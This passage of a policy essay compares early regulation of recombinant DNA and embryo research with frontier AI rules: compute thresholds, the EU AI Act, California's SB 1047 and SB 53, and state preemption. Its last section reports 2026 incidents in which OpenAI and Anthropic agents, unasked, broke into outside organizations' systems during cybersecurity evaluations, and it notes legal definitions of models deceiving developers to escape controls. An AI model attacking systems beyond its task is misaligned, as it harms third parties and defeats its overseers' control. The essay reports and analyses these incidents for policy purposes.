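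The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice at very low doses. Researchers led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put its DNA into K-12 in a P4 laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA didn't infect them. Some other preparations, with two copies joined together, infected mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. The results appeared in March 1979, too late to justify the 1978 revision, but they supported the larger relaxation of 1980.

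### Critics on both sides

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 call for a pause but soon regretted it. He thought the guidelines wasted money and time on an imaginary danger. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA in those years, as he would have predicted, but researchers were working under strict containment, so the absence of illness doesn't show that the containment was needless. The polyoma tests and the feeding studies are better evidence for his view, but scientists didn't have most of that evidence in 1976.

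Other critics thought NIH moved too fast. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that officials had read the polyoma results too favourably, because some of the preparations had infected mice. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the Falmouth meeting had concentrated on epidemics and neglected harm to individuals, such as a laboratory worker whose gut bacteria picked up a gene for a hormone. She also thought that competition from industry and from other countries did much to speed up the relaxation of the rules.

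Wright's account of the pressure is plausible, so the speed of the change doesn't by itself prove that evidence drove it. Later experience has supported those who wanted looser rules for ordinary laboratory work. The risks were still hypothetical when Talbot (1983) reviewed the history in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

### Why loosening was easy

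NIH attached the guidelines to its grants, so it could change them by publishing a notice. In 1977 Congress considered bills to control gene splicing by law, but passed none. If it had passed one with the containment levels written into it, Congress might have had to vote again each time the levels were relaxed.

The drawback was that the 1976 guidelines bound only researchers with NIH support. Companies were free to ignore them, though many promised to comply.

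NIH also had a permanent advisory committee to reconsider the rules. Talbot describes its members as scientists and laypeople, with non-voting representatives from many federal agencies. This resembles planned adaptation, and it continued long after NIH first relaxed the rules. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997) lists five amendments to the 1994 edition of the guidelines in less than three years. But biologists had a strong voice on the committee and stood to benefit from looser rules, so it was better placed to notice needless restrictions than missing ones.

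The guidelines also let researchers learn about the hazard. A P4 requirement made the polyoma experiment expensive and slow but didn't prohibit it, and scientists could measure the outcome by counting how many mice became infected. A complete ban on dangerous combinations would have prevented this experiment, which helped to show which combinations were safe.

NIH found it much harder to loosen the rules for work outside the laboratory. In 1983 it approved a University of California field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued, and federal courts blocked the test because NIH had not properly assessed the test's environmental effects. Researchers didn't release the bacteria until 1987. NIH could easily change its own guidelines, but it still had to follow environmental law. Researchers had also learned little from the P1-to-P4 experiments about what bacteria would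 do in a field.

### Fourteen days

The 14-day limit on embryo research followed the 1978 birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body. An American government advisory board proposed the limit in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984.

At about 15 days a band of cells called the *primitive streak* appears, and the embryo starts to form distinct layers of tissue. After that it can no longer split into twins, so some people think this is when an individual begins to exist. The committee also wanted a limit that inspectors could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's explanation that "everyone can count up to 14".

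The number was a political compromise as well. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes a debate between people who opposed all embryo research and people who would have allowed it for as long as embryos could be kept alive. In 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have stopped the research, but it later ran out of time. Parliament accepted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which made it a crime to keep an embryo in a laboratory after 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. The act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license the research.

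The limit hardly restricted researchers at first. According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, keeping embryos alive was so difficult that 14 days seemed more than enough. This probably made the rule easier to pass, since no laboratory had to give up work it was already doing. In exchange for accepting the limit, scientists got legal permission for the research they could already do.

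The 14-day limit first constrained researchers in 2016. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that an American and a British team grew embryos for up to 14 days and stopped because of the rule, though only the British team was legally bound by it. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, every published experiment of this kind since then has apparently stayed within the limit too.

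### Proposals to extend the limit

Scientists who want more time hope to study miscarriage and congenital disorders, some of which begin in the third and fourth weeks. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its recommendation that researchers keep to 14 days. In 2024 the HFEA went further and recommended changing the law. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* explains that scientists would apply to the regulator case by case to grow embryos for up to 28 days. Parliament would also have to change or remove the reference to the primitive streak, or the old limit would still apply in practice.

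This proposal would keep a general limit but raise it, and would add an individual review for each project that went past the old limit. The HFEA could then refuse an application to grow embryos for 28 days if the experiment needed only 16.

Some opponents reject all embryo research. The HFEA acknowledged that others accept the present law but want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before asking for longer. Their position is reasonable, because laboratories have been able to grow embryos into the second week for only about ten years. But animal embryos offer only some guidance on what scientists would learn from the third and fourth weeks, and nobody can show it without doing the prohibited experiments.

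The law also fits badly with newer research. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that imitate early embryos without fertilizing an egg. Warnock's committee couldn't have known this would happen, and a limit counted in days after fertilization has no meaning for these structures. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, says they fall outside the existing rules. It wants Parliament to define them separately, because treating them as embryos could stop useful work, and to ban anyone from implanting them. It says a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia.

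### Where the law stands

The British government has not adopted the HFEA's proposal. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a minister said that Parliament's programme was too full to reform the act in the current session (Hansard, 2026). Ruth Deech, a former head of the HFEA, suggested letting ministers extend the limit by *statutory instrument*, secondary law that Parliament can approve or reject but normally can't amend. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had her own children through IVF, opposed any extension because she considered individuation important to an embryo's moral status. The Nuffield Council was due to publish its review of the rule in autumn 2026, after a public dialogue that included a summit of more than 100 citizens.

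Parliament has already made other parts of the act easier to change. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026) notes that ministers have used regulations to change how long clinics may store eggs, sperm and embryos. When Parliament amended the act itself in 2008, all the main parties upheld the 14-day limit, according to the campaign group Right To Life UK. No laboratory could grow an embryo long enough to need an extension at that time.

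The Netherlands changed its embryo law in November 2026. Scientists there could previously study only embryos left over from IVF, which were too developed to show what happens just after fertilization. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 38 to 35 to let them create embryos for research, while keeping the 14-day limit. A legislature can therefore revise even a very contentious rule, but this change would have failed if two senators had switched their votes.

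### Evidence, values and who may change the rule

NIH could change its containment levels by issuing a notice, whereas the HFEA needs an act of Parliament to change the 14-day limit. That accounts for much of the difference in speed, and it is a reason for legislators to leave the details to a body that can amend them. But the rules also differed in their basis. The containment levels rested on a prediction about bacteria, and experiments could show that the prediction was too pessimistic. The 14-day limit rests partly on a judgement about what people owe to an embryo. Better culture methods mean the limit now prevents more research, but they haven't shown the judgement to be wrong.

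The years since 1990 shouldn't all be counted as a failure to correct the rule, therefore, because there was little reason to change it until 2016 and many people have continued to support it since. The delay since the HFEA's recommendation is better evidence of lock-in, because the minister blamed a crowded timetable rather than defending the limit on its merits.

A rule that is hard to change can also be useful. People who disliked embryo research had more reason to tolerate it in 1990 if they believed that scientists couldn't move the limit as soon as it became inconvenient. Deech's statutory instrument would make the limit quicker to correct but weaken that assurance, and opponents might resist the next compromise more strongly. That assurance matters less for a technical requirement such as a containment level, where few people care about the number itself as long as the laboratory is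 safe.

In both cases the people asking for change wanted more freedom, and they included the experts the regulators relied on. Neither case shows whether officials could as easily tighten an early rule that proved too weak. The dispute over emergency cooling in reactors suggests that tightening is harder once companies have built to the earlier requirements.

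## Rules for frontier AI written ahead of the systems

Legislators have already tightened and loosened several of their early AI rules. In 2026 the European Union postponed one set of duties by a year or more and added two new bans to the same law. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill on frontier models in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. Many of these rules rely on an early assumption that the amount of computation used in training would remain a good guide to what a model can do.

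### Compute thresholds

A law on frontier AI has to identify dangerous models before anyone has built them. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission, the EU's executive body, thought general-purpose models vary too much for it to list the capabilities that define them. The Commission instead looks mainly at the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication).

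In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains why a threshold based on the size of training runs seemed reasonable. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by using more data and more chips in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. Performance rose steadily with scale, so a regulator could roughly predict a model's abilities from the data and chips used to train it. Only a few companies could afford the largest training runs, so a threshold would cover those companies and exempt everyone else.

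Two thresholds for training compute became common. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. American texts have mostly used 10^26, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290.

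The European Commission can decide that a model below the act's threshold has the same capabilities as models above it, and the act requires it to amend the threshold as technology changes. Caputo still expected the number to matter more than the word "presumed" suggests, because officials with few staff need a simple way to choose which models to examine.

### Models that compute for longer when answering

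The assumption weakened when OpenAI's o1 and its imitators began to get better answers by computing for longer on each question. Engineers call the running of a finished model *inference*. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as 10^0.7, or five times, as much pretraining. Counting in powers of ten,

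effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference.

A model trained with 10^24 operations is at a tenth of the European threshold. If it uses 10,000 times as much inference as usual, Ord's rule implies that it performs like a model trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 operations, or nearly 10^27. It would need only about 27 times as much inference as usual to match a model at the European threshold. The research behind Ord's rule gives a range of 0.5 to 1 in place of 0.7, so this multiple could be anywhere from 10 to 100.

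The rule has limits because extra inference helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving results after a certain point.

DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025 shows that a threshold based on training computation can miss a frontier model. The company's technical report on the underlying model gives 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers used for each piece of text) and 14.8 trillion pieces of training text. Engineers usually count six operations per active parameter for each piece, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Ball wrote that reasoning models caught many thresholds "flat-footed" even though the models were plainly at the frontier.

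A model that crosses the threshold by using a lot of inference is less dangerous in some ways than one that crosses it through training. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times the computation, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Someone who steals the model must also pay to run it. But a user can spend heavily on a few important tasks, and an attacker may need only one good answer.

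Adding inference to the threshold would be hard because the total depends on how each customer uses the model. Ord notes that the existing rules regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would regulate dangerous uses. He considers a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from long inference, but this would be more complicated and leave more borderline cases.

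### Repairs to the thresholds

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the act. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission's admission that training computation is an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count the computation they use for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. This requirement covers computation used when a company runs one reasoning model heavily to produce training material for the next, but not computation used to answer customers. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the European, American and British approaches and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

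The guidelines also treat 10^23 operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose. The European Commission raised this figure from 10^22 in response to a consultation. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. It could therefore add up to 10^24 operations to a model trained on 3 × 10^24 without taking on those duties. This rule gives most companies a clear answer, but a company might greatly improve a model's reasoning with far less computation.

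The 10^25 threshold was starting to cover too many models as large training runs became more common. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to help local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would also let developers argue that their model did not belong in the category. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that by April 2026 tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months and the Commission had still not committed to a change.

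The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. So the legal procedure doesn't explain the delay here, though it partly does for the 14-day limit on embryo research. A bigger obstacle is that a higher threshold would spare more small developers but miss more reasoning models, and a lower one would do the reverse.

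American legislators have kept the October 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations in bills as recent as July 2026, without allowing for the growing capability that developers get from each operation.

### The chapter Europe added late

Legislators were still negotiating the 2021 draft of the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. The act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties in that chapter took effect a year later.

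Every developer of a general-purpose model must, among other duties, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of models above 10^25 operations must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which the European Commission says include loss of control over the model. Some of these duties apply before the model exists, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

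The act gives little detail on how to test a model or how much risk is too much. Much of that detail came in a voluntary code of practice published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties applied. Under the code, each company writes a framework for investigating and addressing its models' risks. Most leading Western developers signed at least the safety chapter, but Meta refused. Europe thus put broad aims into law and filled in the detail later, much as principles-first advocates recommend, although the companies supply much of it themselves.

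Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The office has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to show how it will use them.

Caputo had criticized the act for regulating "models" when the danger increasingly comes from systems and agents built on them. A July 2026 amendment addresses part of this criticism. With some exceptions, the AI Office now supervises any AI system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect the company's premises.

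### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The older part of the act covers high-risk AI, which includes systems for listed uses such as hiring and education, and safety components of regulated products. Its duties include risk management, good data and monitoring after sale. The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament voted for the change on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU, and the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

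In the regulation's preamble, legislators gave three reasons, all of them accurate: late technical standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

The standards were late. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were writing them through a committee of hundreds of experts. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, wrote that the delay surprised few of the people doing the work. He attributed it partly to the complexity of the task, shortages of resources and the need for agreement in such a large committee. Some parts of the act also dealt with matters that no existing international standard covered, so the experts had to work out the requirements from scratch, a difficulty that people who want designs to come before rules would predict.

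In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) made an exceptional decision to skip the final vote on a draft if it did well in its public consultation, and to deal with any comments in the next edition. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the quality management standard as applying from 14 October 2026, ten weeks after the original deadline.

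But standards alone would not have made the law ready. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A company needs to know whether a rule applies to it before it can use a standard to comply. Several countries had also failed to name an authority to enforce the act.

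The chapter on general-purpose models is a useful comparison because its duties began on time. But it had both a code of practice ready and a single European regulator, so the comparison can't separate the effects of late standards and late authorities. The law also didn't make standards a condition of compliance. Companies could have met the duties in their own way, at greater cost and with less certainty, but legislators chose to spare them that. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* describes critics who attribute the delay partly to industry lobbying. Missing standards were probably the main practical reason for the postponement, but they didn't make it unavoidable.

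The delay will have effects after 2027, because a system already on sale when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The company can also keep selling copies of it. Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this gives companies a reason to release their riskier systems early. Systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

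The first version of the postponement would also have let the dates shift depending on how soon standards and guidance were ready. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that companies would then have no firm date to plan for. The final law has fixed dates, which removes that uncertainty unless legislators postpone them again. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) objected instead that the duties themselves are excessive and that the EU had only delayed them.

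The same regulation also tightened the act. From 2 December 2026, the act will ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including general tools that lack reasonable safeguards against generating such content. Legislators said they were responding to the spread of these systems since they passed the act. An early AI rule can therefore become stricter within two years, although few companies would have wanted to defend these products in public.

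### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to have a written safety plan and a means of complete shutdown before they began training a covered model. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required them to hire an auditor every year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. DeepSeek's cheap model, released four months later, supported his point about size. But that point was a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones without the bill's duties too.

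A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report when they release a new model. They usually have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. The law also protects whistleblowers. It sets no limit on risk and gives the state no power to block a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the European maximum.

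SB 53 includes a modest form of planned adaptation. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, though the legislature would have to make any change.

New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the text closer to California's, though companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

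In Utah, even a disclosure bill failed. HB 286 used the same thresholds as SB 53 and also required child protection plans from large chatbot companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

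Colorado has loosened a different kind of early law, a 2024 act that dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

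### Attempts to override state laws

While states were writing these laws, federal politicians and officials repeatedly tried to stop them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces much of the sequence:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones.
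- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- In July 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations and would bar states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan had published an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would bar state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed it and predicted that companies would use it to challenge state protections in court.

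A ban on state AI rules is also a general rule written before the systems exist. Its drafters have to assume that if a danger appears during the ban that states ought to deal with, Congress will deal with it instead. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia's objection that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, answered that states may define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties, which small companies are least able to handle. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

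In November 2026, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A federal minimum lets states respond to new dangers, but developers would still have to follow different state laws, and someone would have to decide which laws are more protective.

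On 29 September 2026, Trump and six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed another voluntary commitment, a White House accord that is not legally enforceable. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

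### Anthropic's rule for itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, written in September 2023, was one of the first if-then commitments by an AI company. It included a pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind. The company wrote detailed requirements for the next level of danger, but put off writing requirements for the level after that until its models came closer to reaching it.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

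The original pledge demanded little of Anthropic while its models were far from the danger levels. A pause in 2026 would have been a much greater burden, and rivals that had made no such promise could have kept working. Supporters of binding rules can reasonably say that a law would have removed this problem by applying to everyone. Skeptics of early rules can answer that the company found its 2023 plan unworkable and was lucky to be able to change it. Both may be right, but competitors' progress doesn't show whether the safeguards were adequate. Under SB 53, a company could make a similar change to its published framework and would only have to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

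### What the rules demand of a model not yet built

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main demands | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; report incidents | In force; fines possible since August |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses and safety parts of products | Risk management, data quality, monitoring | Starts December 2027 and August 2028 |
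| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Means of shutdown; no release at unreasonable risk; audits | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Published framework and release report; incident reports | In force since January |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Starts January 2027 |
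| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | Risk disclosure and incident reports | Bill under revision |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Safety plans and risk reports | Voluntary; rewritten in February |

None of the American measures in force or about to take effect sets a maximum level of risk. A company planning its next model can find out fairly easily what it will have to publish, which is the kind of certainty that advocates of writing rules first promise. But the company can comply without showing that the model is safe.

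### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the investigations that followed. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets. Both companies paused some work, and OpenAI paused more in September after further incidents.

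SB 53 was in force throughout, but its definition of a critical safety incident fits these events poorly. The definition covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that happens during a test and injures nobody could easily fall outside both categories.

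The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year by July, but the AI Office couldn't yet impose fines. The act's definition also excludes models used only for research or development before release, and at least one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was internal. Ansari cites legal research that finds the act does apply to AI systems companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but says nobody has worked out what those duties mean in practice. New York's law had not taken effect, and nobody had signed the White House accord. Ordinary laws on hacking and negligence applied, as they do to any company.

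Supporters of early rules can argue that these laws were too weak to test their position fairly. The laws required companies to describe their precautions, but no official had the power to inspect the tests in advance or stop them. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has since called for mandatory incident reporting and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. That power would also need to cover testing, because these agents did their damage during evaluations.

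Designs-first advocates can point to the same detail. Legislators had mostly pictured criminals misusing a finished model after its release, so they attached duties to releases and casualties. Even SB 1047 exempted training and reasonable evaluation from its main duty to assess a model's risks before use. Its requirements for a safety plan and a means of shutdown would still have applied, and might have helped. But a legislator who has read the reports on the July attack can write a better rule on testing than anyone could have in 2024.

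On the principles-first view, a broad duty on companies to keep their systems from harming outsiders would have covered the tests even if no one had foreseen them. The duty would have needed a regulator with enough access to notice poor precautions before an accident. Trahan's revised bill would widen incident reporting, and a new bipartisan group of House members plans to investigate AI failures as they happen and report their causes to Congress.
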